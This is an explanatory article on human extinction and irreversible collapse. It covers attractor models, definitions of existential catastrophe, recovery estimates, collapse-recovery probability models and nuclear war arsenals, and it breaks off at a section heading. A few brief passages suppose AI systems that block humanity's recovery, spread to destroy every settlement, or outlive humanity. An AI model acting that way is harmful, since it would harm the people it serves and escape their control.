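# Human extinction and irreversible collapse from AI, nuclear war or climate extremes

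## What does it mean to call extinction an attractor?

Human extinction is the death of every human being, with no descendants. Philosophers and risk analysts usually study it alongside irreversible collapse, in which some people survive but industrial civilisation disappears across the world and never returns. The causes they discuss most include nuclear war, climate extremes and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Unlike the disasters of recorded history, either outcome would be permanent. To describe this permanence, some writers call extinction an attractor, a term from mathematics for a state, or set of states, that a system moves towards from many starting points and then stays near.

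A heated house in winter shows what an attractor is. Suppose it is −10 °C outside, and the house has hot-water radiators and a thermostat that switches the boiler on at 18 °C and off at 20 °C. If the house starts at 10 °C, the boiler warms it to 20 °C, and the temperature then swings between 18 and 20 °C. If it starts at 25 °C, it cools to 18 °C and settles into the same cycle. Mathematicians call a repeating loop like this a limit cycle. But if the house starts at −2 °C, the water in the pipes is frozen, so the boiler cannot send heat round, and the house cools to −10 °C and stays there. This is a fixed point, a state that does not change once the system reaches it. The house therefore has two attractors, the limit cycle and the fixed point. Each has a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting temperatures that lead to it, and the border between the two basins is at 0 °C.

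In models with chance transitions, an absorbing state is one that the system cannot leave once it has entered. The frozen house is not in such a state, because a plumber with a heat gun could still rescue it. But suppose that the boiler has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking each night and that nobody makes the parts any more. "Broken" is then an absorbing state. The boiler will eventually break with probability one, even though nothing draws a warm, well-kept house towards a broken boiler.

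### A model of civilisation

A simple model from the literature on reducing future suffering puts civilisation in the place of the house. Three quantities make up the state of the world, s = (p, c, a). The first, p, is a list of shares adding up to 1, which gives the relative power of different value systems (sets of aims that people or other agents act on). Cooperation between those value systems is c, which runs from 0, where everyone acts from pure self-interest, to 1, where all pursue a perfect compromise. Technological capability is a, from 0 for no technology to 1 for a world in which every physically possible technology is available or easy to make. A function f gives the change from one step to the next:

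s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t))

Innovation, changes in values and shifts of influence all enter through f, and a fixed point is any state at which f(s) = 0.

Many different worlds could be fixed points. One value system might hold all the power permanently, or several might share it in a lasting balance, with or without full cooperation. Technology might reach its physical limit or stall below it. Extinction is the case a = 0, where no civilisation remains that can shape the world. In that case p and c lose their meaning, and a stays at 0 because nobody is left to invent anything.

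That makes extinction a fixed point, but a fixed point need not attract. A pencil balanced on its tip is at a fixed point too, yet the slightest touch topples it. For extinction to attract in the strict sense, f would have to push a downwards from nearby states, but a has mostly risen over human history. Poor technology alone does not push a small band with stone tools towards zero; present civilisation grew from such bands. The decline towards extinction begins when too few people remain to sustain a population. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, cite estimates of this minimum viable population that range from 150 to 40,000 people. They are also persuaded by an earlier argument that even a chain of disasters would have difficulty killing everyone without one decisive blow.

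The basin around extinction therefore looks small, and "absorbing state" is the more exact term for what makes extinction special. Using this term requires a version of the model that includes chance, where a war or an accident can move *a* from a high value straight to zero.

The model also doesn't guarantee that civilisation converges on anything. An attractor draws in many starting points, but the world's present condition may lie outside every basin of attraction. Technology might settle while values keep drifting or cycling. One could likewise have argued that animals and plants must evolve towards a stable equilibrium, but in billions of years they have not. The argument for convergence is that a drifting civilisation leaves unstable conditions and stops only at a stable one, and over cosmic timescales it has many chances to stop. This argument is fairly abstract, and it doesn't show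 which stable state would come first.

### Extinction among the possible futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, sorted humanity's long-run prospects into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Recurrent collapse is a limit cycle in which civilisation endlessly falls and rises again. On a plateau, technology levels off not far above where it is now. In posthumanity, technology has radically changed features of the human condition such as population size, life expectancy or people's control over their own experience.

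The probabilities of these families change differently over longer periods. "If humanity goes extinct, it stays extinct," Bostrom wrote, so the cumulative probability of extinction can only rise, whereas a posthuman civilisation might later revert to a human condition. Recurrent collapse becomes less likely over longer periods because it needs a mechanism that brings down every civilisation that arises but never kills everybody. If each cycle has some chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough, the pattern ends with probability one unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough.

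The proviso about shrinking applies to extinction too. Let r₁ be the risk of extinction in the coming century, r₂ the risk in the century after for a humanity that has got that far, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

With a constant risk of 0.1% per century, humanity has a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a million. If the risk instead starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning that it is permanent once reached, but humanity may never reach it. Bostrom gave reasons why the risk might fall in this way: self-sustaining colonies in space, planning by machines far more intelligent than people, and the possibility that most of the dangerous inventions will arrive within a few centuries,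 after which the period of greatest danger will have passed.

Baum and colleagues divide civilisation's possible futures differently, into four classes. These are status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is; catastrophe trajectories; technological transformation; and astronomical trajectories, in which civilisation spreads beyond the Earth. They doubt that any status quo can last, if only because the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. They divide catastrophes more finely than Bostrom does, according to what the survivors have left. Everyone may die, or people may survive with neither agriculture nor industry, or with agriculture alone. Survivors may then stay in that condition, recover, or be killed by a further catastrophe. So extinction can come long after the event that caused it, when the last of a series of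 small populations dies out.

### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe, extinction and s-risk

A global catastrophe does serious damage to human wellbeing worldwide, whether or not people recover from it. Bostrom's example is a pandemic that kills 95% of the population while a few groups survive in quarantine. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far more than has ever occurred on Earth, whether or not humanity survives.

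The boundaries are less clear than these one-line definitions suggest, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) examines them case by case in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Existential catastrophe is not the same as the end of the human species. Our species must end at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is premature extinction. Evolution into a different species, or replacement by other intelligent beings with good lives, need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. And people would survive several outcomes that analysts fear just as much, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. The table applies the four terms to such cases.

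| Case | Global catastrophe | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe | S-risk come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 95% of people and the rest rebuild | Yes | No | No | No |
| A nuclear war leaves survivors at subsistence level for good | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A dictatorship controls the world permanently | Yes | No | Yes | Only if the suffering is astronomical |
| Everyone dies next century and nothing replaces humanity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
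| AI systems with good lives of their own outlive humanity | Yes, if people die violently or early | Yes | Disputed | No |
| A sadist creates and tortures an astronomical number of people for some decades, then life returns to normal | Yes | No | Depends on the definition | Yes |

Greaves's own preference is to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average of the possible values of the future weighted by their probabilities. Write E for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, E_C for its expected value supposing that event C happens, and E_X for its expected value supposing that humanity dies out at once and painlessly. Leaving permanence aside for a moment, C is an existential catastrophe if

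E − E_C > α(E − E_X)

where α is some large fraction, say 0.5 or 0.9. "Supposing that C happens" means following what C would cause. If a regime has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, the day on which people find out brings terrible news but causes no further loss, and on Greaves's definition the catastrophe was the takeover.

One of her cases shows why she prefers this to speaking of lost "potential". A dictatorship takes over the world and will last until humanity's end unless somebody overthrows it, which has a 1% chance of happening. If we use invented values of 100 for E, 0 for E_X and 5 for a future under the regime, then E_C is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or 5.95, and the loss of about 94 passes even the stricter threshold. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, the takeover would not count as a loss, because that future remains possible. A state that is very hard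 to leave can therefore be an existential catastrophe even if it is not absorbing.

The sadist example in the table also comes from Greaves. If the victims outnumber everyone otherwise expected to live after 2200, the loss of expected value can match that from extinction, even though the harm ends within the century. Greaves regards the case as unrealistic, and her preferred definition of existential catastrophe excludes it by requiring that the loss be permanent. This sensibly keeps attention on likelier dangers, but it also means that an s-risk could fully materialize without counting as an existential catastrophe.

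A deeper problem is that these definitions measure other events against extinction, so they pick out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. Greaves notes that some people deny that it is, for instance because they give strong priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. For someone who expects the future to contain more bad than good, E is lower than E_X. The right-hand side of the inequality is then negative, so even an event that changes nothing satisfies it. Greaves accepts that such a person needs a different benchmark.

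### Why it matters that a state lasts

Much of the interest in attractors comes from longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) calculates that 10¹⁴ people could live in the future if humanity stays on Earth for about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries. It also quotes an estimate of 10³⁶ if people settle the Milky Way. These totals matter to present choices only if something done today still makes a difference when those people are alive, and the effects of most actions seem to fade long before then.

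Greaves and MacAskill look for states that last. An action that moves the world into one such state instead of another has an effect for as long as both would have persisted. Extinction is the clearest example, but they also consider choices among lasting states in which people survive. An earlier draft of their paper used the term "attractor states", while the 2021 version uses "persistent states". The newer term is safer because it implies only that the state endures, not that the world is pulled towards it. As the forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* points out, nobody has to forecast the distant future in detail if the world could enter one of these states soon and would then remain there.

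Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2022) sets out what such a strategy requires of its target state, S. S must be better in expectation than its absence, and people must be able to make it substantially more likely. S must tend to last once it exists, and so must its absence. Otherwise the world would have reached S anyway, and the effort would only have brought it forward. A collapse from which survivors recover in a thousand years does not meet this last condition. Preventing it may spare people enormous harm, but the lasting difference Tarsney has in mind largely disappears with the recovery.

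With extinction, S is humanity's survival. Extinction is permanent, but survival is less persistent. Suppose again that the risk of extinction is a constant 0.1% per century, and that an action adds one percentage point to the chance that humanity survives the present century. In 10,000 years, the action still adds about 0.9 points to the chance that people exist. In a million years it adds next to nothing, because by then humanity has almost certainly died out from another cause. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives Tarsney's term for later events that wipe out a difference in this way, "exogenous nullifying events". An example is an asteroid that would have killed everybody with or without the action.

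In an earlier version, Tarsney (2020) called the resulting objection "Weak Attractors", meaning that the world may not stay long enough in the states longtermists aim for. In his models, the case for longtermism holds up well if one simply maximises expected value and accepts tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, but on some plausible views of the world it depends heavily on those tiny probabilities.

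### Attractors of the climate

Climate scientists use the same vocabulary for the planet, whose state consists of things like temperature and ice cover. Here the pull towards an attractor is physical. Ice reflects sunlight, which keeps the surface cold and preserves the ice, so a planet that has frozen over tends to stay frozen.

Extinction can be an attractor for civilisation even when the climate that caused it eventually ends. A frozen Earth might thaw after millions of years, once volcanoes had put enough carbon dioxide into the air, but humans would still be extinct. To cause extinction, a climate only has to last until the survivors run out of food and ways to get more. Even the few years of cold and darkness after a large nuclear war might be long enough to start an irreversible decline, although they are not an attractor because the soot eventually falls out of the air. A climate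 can also change permanently without hastening extinction, as in one of Greaves's examples of existential catastrophe, where the change massively lowers the number of people the Earth can support.

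## When does a collapse become irreversible?

A collapse is irreversible if the survivors' descendants never rebuild industry, whether they die out early or live on without it until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Recovery might fail because too few people survive to sustain a population, because the survivors lack knowledge, seeds, metals or fuel, because the environment stays too hostile for farming, or because some power stops them from rebuilding. Many of these obstacles would only delay recovery, but a small population without modern technology runs some risk of dying out in every century of delay.

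### What past collapses show

Many regional societies have collapsed. Sabin Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits that definition, although farming continued across most of its territory. A worldwide loss of industry would be a much greater loss of complexity.

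The video channel A Happier World describes several disasters in its summary of the chapter on collapse in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future*. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and Europe's population took two centuries to recover. The atomic bombing of Hiroshima killed about 140,000 people, but a limited train service was running within days and the city's population recovered within a decade. Rome's population fell drastically in the fifth century and did not pass its ancient peak of over a million until the 1930s.

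Florian Jehn (2024) describes a study in which Wand and Hoyer fitted a curve to 23 regional histories of social complexity from Seshat, a database of past societies. A region typically took about 2,500 years to get from early farming or herding to the complexity of a preindustrial state. Survivors who kept some farming and some books would start further along that curve.

This record gives some reason to expect recovery, but no known disaster has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so history contains no example of the kind of collapse considered here. Hiroshima's survivors had help from the rest of Japan, and medieval Europeans still had their ploughs, animals and trading partners. The record also has a selection effect, because nobody would be studying economic history today if an earlier collapse had permanently reduced humanity to scattered bands.

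Most writers who have weighed this evidence still expect recovery. According to the channel's account of MacAskill's chapter, humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, though it could take centuries. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), likewise thinks survivors could probably re-establish civilisation, partly because isolated peoples have built civilisations independently several times. Haydn Belfield, commenting on the video, said the main conclusion of his chapter in the collection *How Worlds Collapse* was that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that nobody can rule them out.

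Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse for later progress than today's. If survivors rebuilt their factories under a tyranny that lasted forever, the collapse would have been reversible but would still have led to an existential catastrophe.

### Too few survivors

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez examined whether a collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. She thought extinction exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity died but infrastructure and climate were intact, and very unlikely if 90% died, with heavy damage and severe cooling. In her worst case, a war with nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people, leaving 800,000 out of 8 billion. She thought extinction fairly unlikely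 even then.

Rodriguez argues that survivors could live for a time on the stored food and supplies the dead left behind. In her mildest case, this "grace period" lasts between a year and a decade. In that time, those who did not already know how to farm, fish or hunt would have to learn. She estimates that there are between 1 and 2 billion subsistence farmers, so if deaths fell evenly, a catastrophe that killed 99.99% of people would still leave 100,000 to 200,000 of them.

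She also discusses evidence against her view. The Franklin expedition, a well-supplied party of more than 100 explorers, died in the Arctic because its members could not hunt as the local Inuit did. People can starve in an unfamiliar place where others live comfortably, so the number of survivors matters less than whether enough of them know the land.

Recovery also requires a minimum viable population, which Rodriguez defines as the smallest number of people who would keep enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. She estimates it at 100 to 1,000, while Baum and colleagues cite estimates from 150 to 40,000. These estimates apply to people who can meet and have children together, so the world total can mislead. If 800,000 people lived in 800 isolated groups of 1,000, each group would reach the top of Rodriguez's range but fall far short of 40,000. Rodriguez expects small groups to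 find one another, sometimes by crossing distances as large as England or Wales, but she worries that they might avoid contact for fear of disease.

Even a group that drops below the minimum may recover, though it becomes more prone to inherited disease and more likely to die out. Rodriguez gives the example of the world's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived between 600 and 800 years ago.

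The strongest argument that humanity would survive is that extinction requires everyone to die. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in n groups, each of which dies out with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that every group dies out is then qⁿ.

| Size of each group | Number of groups | Chance that a given group dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 99% | About 1 in 3,000 |
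| 10,000 | 80 | 99% | 45% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 90% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 99% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 8 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez considers 99% too pessimistic for groups of 10,000 or more. Her own upper limits are 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for one of 100,000.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance that one cause, such as a long failure of harvests everywhere, kills all the groups, the chance of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that correlation would make her calculations too optimistic. She thinks the assumption is fairly sound at 99.99% mortality, when groups would be small and far apart, and she points out that no catastrophe is likely to affect all regions equally.

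She judges that extinction becomes more likely than survival somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, when 99.999% to 99.9999% of people have died. This threshold is her judgement, not a result of the calculations above. Her analysis covers only one generation and leaves out any later catastrophe, so a population she counts as surviving could still dwindle over the following centuries.

A surviving population might dwindle because families are small. In *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) argue that fertility rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise, until it became vulnerable to threats that a larger population could survive. At 1.5 children per woman, each generation is about 70% as large as the one before, even if almost all children survive. At that rate, 800,000 people would become fewer than 1,000 in 19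 generations, or under 600 years. *Population After a Catastrophe* adds that today's world has centuries to solve this problem before its population falls below a billion, whereas the survivors of a catastrophe may have less time and fewer people to work on it.

But today's low fertility goes together with cities, long schooling and reliable contraception, most of which a collapse would take away. Rodriguez expects the surviving population to grow at least as fast as in early human history, because survivors would know about germs, clean water and rehydration. Low fertility could end humanity only if people kept preferring small families for hundreds of years after modern conditions had disappeared.

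The population might also stop shrinking but never return to its earlier size. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) examines this possibility with standard population models. If a population grows until it reaches a limit set by land and food, a disaster has no lasting effect on its size. If it grows by the same percentage every year, killing 99% of people makes every later generation 99% smaller than it would have been. In a summary of their 2025 chapter, Alexandrie and Eden write that the usual case for giving priority to preventing extinction depends on the population partly recovering from a lesser catastrophe. A population that stayed small might also struggle to support the many specialists industry needs.

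### Lost knowledge, seeds, metals and fuel

In another analysis, Rodriguez asked whether survivors would industrialise again. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably substantially wrong. It is still useful because it sets out the obstacles one by one.

Skills can disappear even when people can still see what those skills produced. For centuries, Europeans could see the Pantheon but could not make concrete as the Romans had. The inhabitants of one island in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes for generations and could not leave. Small populations are especially prone to such losses. Most pupils turn out a little worse than their teachers, and progress depends on the rare pupil who turns out better. A small group has few such pupils, so its skills get worse as they are passed on.

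Rodriguez answers that modern survivors would have books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and around 80,000 of them are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books can last for centuries in a dry climate. They would help most with things that people can try for themselves, such as crop rotation, hygiene and simple chemistry. They are a poor substitute for practice in surgery or toolmaking, and after several generations without schools, survivors might no longer be able to read them or understand the language they were written in.

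Metals look like a smaller problem. Cities contain huge amounts of refined iron, copper and aluminium, and melting these down would take survivors much less effort than smelting ore. Old machinery would also save them time. The first precise metal screw threads took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but someone who found a good lead screw in an abandoned workshop could use it to cut many more. In the 1980s a machinist showed that the first tools need not come from a factory by building a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap, although he had modern knowledge and a working society around him.

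If farming had stopped altogether, survivors would have to find seed that grows true from one generation to the next. Rodriguez suggests traditional varieties from seed vaults, though someone would have to reach a vault while the seed was still alive. Survivors could use manure, wood ash and crushed bone as fertiliser. They would eventually have to mine phosphorus, which Rodriguez thinks is abundant enough for several more centuries. But *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe*, a forum post, suggests that if civilisation collapsed repeatedly, reserves would probably run out around the second or third time that people rebuilt.

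The main dispute is about fuel. Industrial processes such as making steel, brick and cement need intense heat, which came mostly from coal in the first industrial revolution. A Happier World warns that people are rapidly using up the easily accessible coal and that 80 million survivors would find it incredibly hard to industrialise without it. It concludes that people should leave the remaining coal in the ground, both as insurance and to protect the climate.

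Rodriguez replies that plenty of coal remains within reach. The North Antelope Rochelle mine, an open pit in the United States, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Great Britain produced in 1850. This shows that a lot of coal still lies near the surface, but not that people with picks and carts could dig it at that rate, or that survivors on other continents could get any of it.

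Survivors might burn charcoal instead of coal. People make charcoal by heating wood with little air. If a hectare of managed woodland yields 5 tonnes of dry wood a year and kilns turn a fifth of it into charcoal, replacing the 50 million tons of coal that Britain produced in 1850 would take about 50 million hectares, roughly twice the area of the United Kingdom. If 99% of humanity had died, the survivors would have enough land, but felling and moving 250 million tonnes of wood a year would be much harder.

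Survivors would not need that much energy at first. Waterwheels and windmills can drive machinery directly, and with copper wire and magnets they can generate electricity. Rodriguez mentions a traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator. It produced over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, more than half of the roughly 90,000 that the average American uses in all forms of energy. A recovering society could have some electricity long before it had modern living standards. Scarce coal seems more likely to make industry slower and smaller than to prevent it, at least after a first collapse. Rodriguez is much less sure that resources would last through many collapses.

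History is little guide to how long reindustrialisation would take, because the industrial revolution happened only once. Farming, by contrast, began independently in several regions within about 5,000 years, once the climate had settled after the last ice age. The industrial revolution may have needed a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Or it may have been about to happen in several places, and the others copied Britain because it industrialised first. Some historians think that Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising.

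Rodriguez's central estimate is that, if history were rerun, going from farming to industry would take 10,000 years on average, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. A more pessimistic version, which assumes Britain was very lucky to industrialize, gives an average of 90,000 years. She expects survivors of a collapse to make the transition 3 to 90 times faster than their ancestors did, which lowers the two averages to 100–3,700 years and 1,000–33,000 years.

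The speed-up is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from multiplying separate guesses about physical materials (0.5 to 1.5), books (1.1 to 2), population growth (1.1 to 3), institutions and culture (5 to 10) and a possible aversion to technology (0.9 to 1). Rodriguez calls the factor for institutions and culture, by far the largest, very speculative. Without it, the survivors would progress between about half and nine times as fast as people did originally.

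She put the odds of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She calculated this range by comparing the time needed for recovery with a natural extinction risk of at most 1 in 870,000 per year, a bound based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*. With a looser bound of 1 in 14,000 per year, based on the shorter record of our own species, the odds in her pessimistic scenario fall to between 32% and 93%. In both calculations, she assumed that the survivors will recover unless they die out first. This excludes the possibility that society stays permanently stuck, which was one of the things she set out to assess.

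### A lasting change in the environment

A catastrophe might leave enough people and knowledge to rebuild but take away the conditions for farming. Farming took hold in many regions only after the last ice age, so it may require a stable and temperate climate. Hunting and gathering can sustain small groups in a harsher climate, but people need a food surplus before many of them can become smiths, teachers or chemists.

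How long a change in climate lasts matters as much as how severe it is. In Rodriguez's cases, the cooling after a nuclear war lasts at most a decade, so survivors can farm again if they get through a few terrible years. After extreme global warming, temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years, and farming could become much harder than it was for the first farmers. Extreme warming is the main reason she now considers permanent stagnation more likely than she did when she wrote the draft.

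*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* is more optimistic. It suggests that survivors who took more than 10,000 years to rebuild might start from a better position than those who took 500, because forests would have regrown and the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air. Rodriguez gives a much longer timescale for temperature to recover. If she is right, the forests would recover well before the climate.

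Lasting warming would affect regions differently, and those now too cold for crops might become usable. A hostile climate would make a collapse irreversible only if it prevented productive farming nearly everywhere for longer than the survivors could last. Damage from slow pollution might matter little after one collapse but add up over many. The post lists toxic metals, long-lived radioactive substances and accumulating diseases as possible examples.

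### A power that prevents rebuilding

Survivors might also be able to rebuild but be stopped by other people. After a collapse caused by technology, some might reject it and try to force everyone else to do the same. Rodriguez doubts that such a ban could last, because every group would have to join in, and a group that broke it would soon be better fed and better armed. The ban would also have to cover nearly everything, since there are many routes to industry. Survivors who refused to burn fossil fuels, for example, could still use charcoal, water and wind. Past bans have been narrower. States have outlawed lasers designed to blind people, for instance, but developers got round the ban with lasers that dazzle temporarily.

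Enforcing a worldwide ban on rebuilding industry would require surveillance and weapons that a preindustrial society does not have. Human coercion is therefore an unlikely cause of permanent collapse, because anyone able to impose the ban would already have much of the technology it prohibited. AI systems could block recovery without human industry if they were able to maintain themselves.

### A model of collapse and recovery

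All four obstacles change how likely survivors are to recover in a given century and how likely they are to die out. A small model shows how these two probabilities affect the outcome. In each century, civilisation has some chance of collapsing, dying out directly or reaching lasting safety, where it faces no further risk of extinction. A collapsed society either recovers, dies out or stays collapsed. The model's probabilities are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

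| State at the start of a century | Civilisation | Collapse | Extinction | Lasting safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation | 0.969 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Collapse | 0.10 | 0.895 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the model, extinction and lasting safety are permanent. A collapsed society has a 0.10 probability of recovering and a 0.005 probability of dying out each century, for a total of 0.105, so it stays collapsed for an average of 1/0.105, or 9.5 centuries. The chance that it dies out without recovering is 0.005/0.105, or 4.8%.

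A society that recovers can collapse again. Let x be the chance of eventual extinction starting from civilisation, and y the chance starting from collapse. Then

x = (0.001 + 0.02y)/0.031

y = (0.005 + 0.10x)/0.105

The solution is x ≈ 16% and y ≈ 20%, so a single collapse lowers civilisation's chance of eventual safety by about 4 percentage points, from 84% to 80%. On average, civilisation collapses 1.7 times before it reaches either extinction or safety. Although 95% of collapses end in recovery, about half of the 16% risk comes from extinction during a collapse. The other half comes from extinction without a collapse immediately before it.

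The results are sensitive to the chance of recovery. If a permanently hostile climate reduced it from 10% to 0.1% per century and everything else stayed the same, 83% of collapses would end in extinction, and the chance of eventual extinction starting from civilisation would rise from 16% to 64%. The risk of extinction in each century after a collapse would be unchanged, but people would remain in danger for longer, an average of 167 centuries per collapse.

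*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* sets out several larger models of this kind. They separate preindustrial from industrial societies, and settlements on other planets from settlements around other stars. In the simplest version, as in the table, every recovered civilisation has the same prospects as the one before. In the "decay" version, each collapse uses up resources and leaves the next civilisation worse off. If the chance of recovery in the small model halves with every collapse, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of eventual extinction becomes 26%. The first collapse then lowers the chance of eventual safety by about 9 percentage points instead of 4.

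According to the post, if resources limit humanity to a few attempts at rebuilding, people should preserve materials that several later civilisations could use, which may matter more than speeding up the next recovery. A nuclear war would then be worse than a pandemic with the same death toll, since it would also destroy buildings, machines and stockpiles.

Smaller setbacks also matter because they prolong the dangerous period. In the post's example, humanity faces a 0.2% annual risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe until it settles another planet. A depression that delayed settlement by ten years would lower the chance of achieving it before such a catastrophe by about 2%. If the catastrophe would reduce humanity's long-term prospects by a fifth, the depression would reduce them by about 0.4%. The post gives these numbers only as a rough indication.

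In models like these, the probabilities don't depend on how a society reached its present state, or on its values or politics. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* reports on research in which a technological civilisation's endurance depends on how it governs itself, uses resources and recovers. If so, the probabilities depend partly on a civilisation's choices, and a long-lasting one might learn to change them.

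### Does endless risk make extinction certain?

Extinction becomes certain if the state of lasting safety is removed from the model and its 0.01 probability is added to the chance that civilisation simply continues. Extinction then happens after an average of about 61,000 years and ten collapses. Bostrom's endless cycle of recurrent collapse has probability zero in both versions of the model.

Humanity could be truly safe even if some risk remained. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on again be the risks of extinction in successive centuries, with none of them equal to 1. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … adds up to a finite number. The chance of surviving every century is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, and for small r, 1 − r is close to e^(−r). The product therefore behaves like e^(−(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)), which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit.

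A falling risk is therefore not always enough for humanity to survive indefinitely. If the risk in century n is 10% divided by n (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a million years, but the sum of the risks is infinite and extinction is eventually certain. If the risk is instead 10% divided by n² (10%, 2.5%, 1.1%, 0.6% and so on), the risks add up to about 16% and humanity has an 84% chance of surviving forever. Physics may eventually end all life, so "forever" is an idealisation, but how fast the risk falls matters over any long period.

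According to one argument in the literature on reducing future suffering, extinction may be all but inevitable if civilisation's values and technology drift forever, because they will sooner or later form a dangerous combination. This is correct under certain assumptions. Suppose that the world moves among a finite number of conditions with fixed chances of moving between them, that it can reach a dangerous one from any of them, and that each visit to a dangerous one carries some fixed chance of killing everyone. Extinction then has probability one, though it may take a long time. If the dangerous combination arises once every 10,000 years on average and is fatal one time in a hundred, humanity can expect to last about a million years.

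The most doubtful assumption is that the danger stays the same at each visit. People's values may keep drifting while they get steadily better at surviving their mistakes. Suppose that civilisation consists of separate settlements, each with a 10% chance per century of destroying itself, and that the number of settlements grows by one every century, with survivors replacing any that are lost. The chance of losing them all at once is 10% in the first century, 1% in the second and 0.1% in the third. These chances add up to a finite sum, and civilisation has an 89% chance of lasting forever, even though no settlement ever becomes wiser or safer. This requires the settlements to fail independently. A war between them, or an AI system that spread to all of them, could destroy them together, and if the chance of that never fell, extinction would again be certain.

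## Could a nuclear war kill everyone or prevent recovery?

A large nuclear war could kill most of humanity within a few years, and hunger would probably cause most of the deaths. Blast, fire and radiation would kill people mainly in and around the targets. The threat to everyone else is nuclear winter, years of cold and darkness caused by soot rising from burning cities into the upper atmosphere. Nuclear winter could ruin harvests on several continents at once, which might cause many separate groups of survivors to fail together.

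Nuclear winter requires a chain of events. Weapons set cities on fire, and soot from the fires rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There it blocks sunlight, so the surface cools, crops fail and people starve. Researchers understand the climate part of this chain fairly well. They know much less about how many warheads would hit cities, how modern cities would burn, and what people would do as food ran out.

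### How large could the war be?

In the mid-1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads. By January 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 in nine countries, about 9,600 of them in military stockpiles. Russia had about 4,300 of the stockpiled warheads, the United States 3,700 and China 600. France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had about 1,000 between them.

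New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Both countries have more warheads in storage, and no treaty now stops them from loading these onto missiles and bombers already in service. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) notes that essentially all nuclear-armed states are modernising or expanding their arsenals.

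The most severe modern results are for a very large war. In one scenario, based on *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008), 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit cities and send up 180 million tonnes of soot. A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

Congress asked the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the subject, and their committee considered smaller wars. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four scenarios, with 2,000 warheads, 400 warheads, 150 warheads and a single detonation. The committee assumed that countries would fire about half their stockpiles and keep the rest to deter others. The 4,400-warhead war is therefore more than twice as large as the committee's largest. But soot depends on what burns, so a war with half as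 many warheads could produce much more or much less than half the soot.

The committee examined what researchers know about each step in the causal chain. It left out radioactive fallout and ran no models of its own, so its report gives no temperature or death toll for any of the four wars.

### Would the soot reach the stratosphere?

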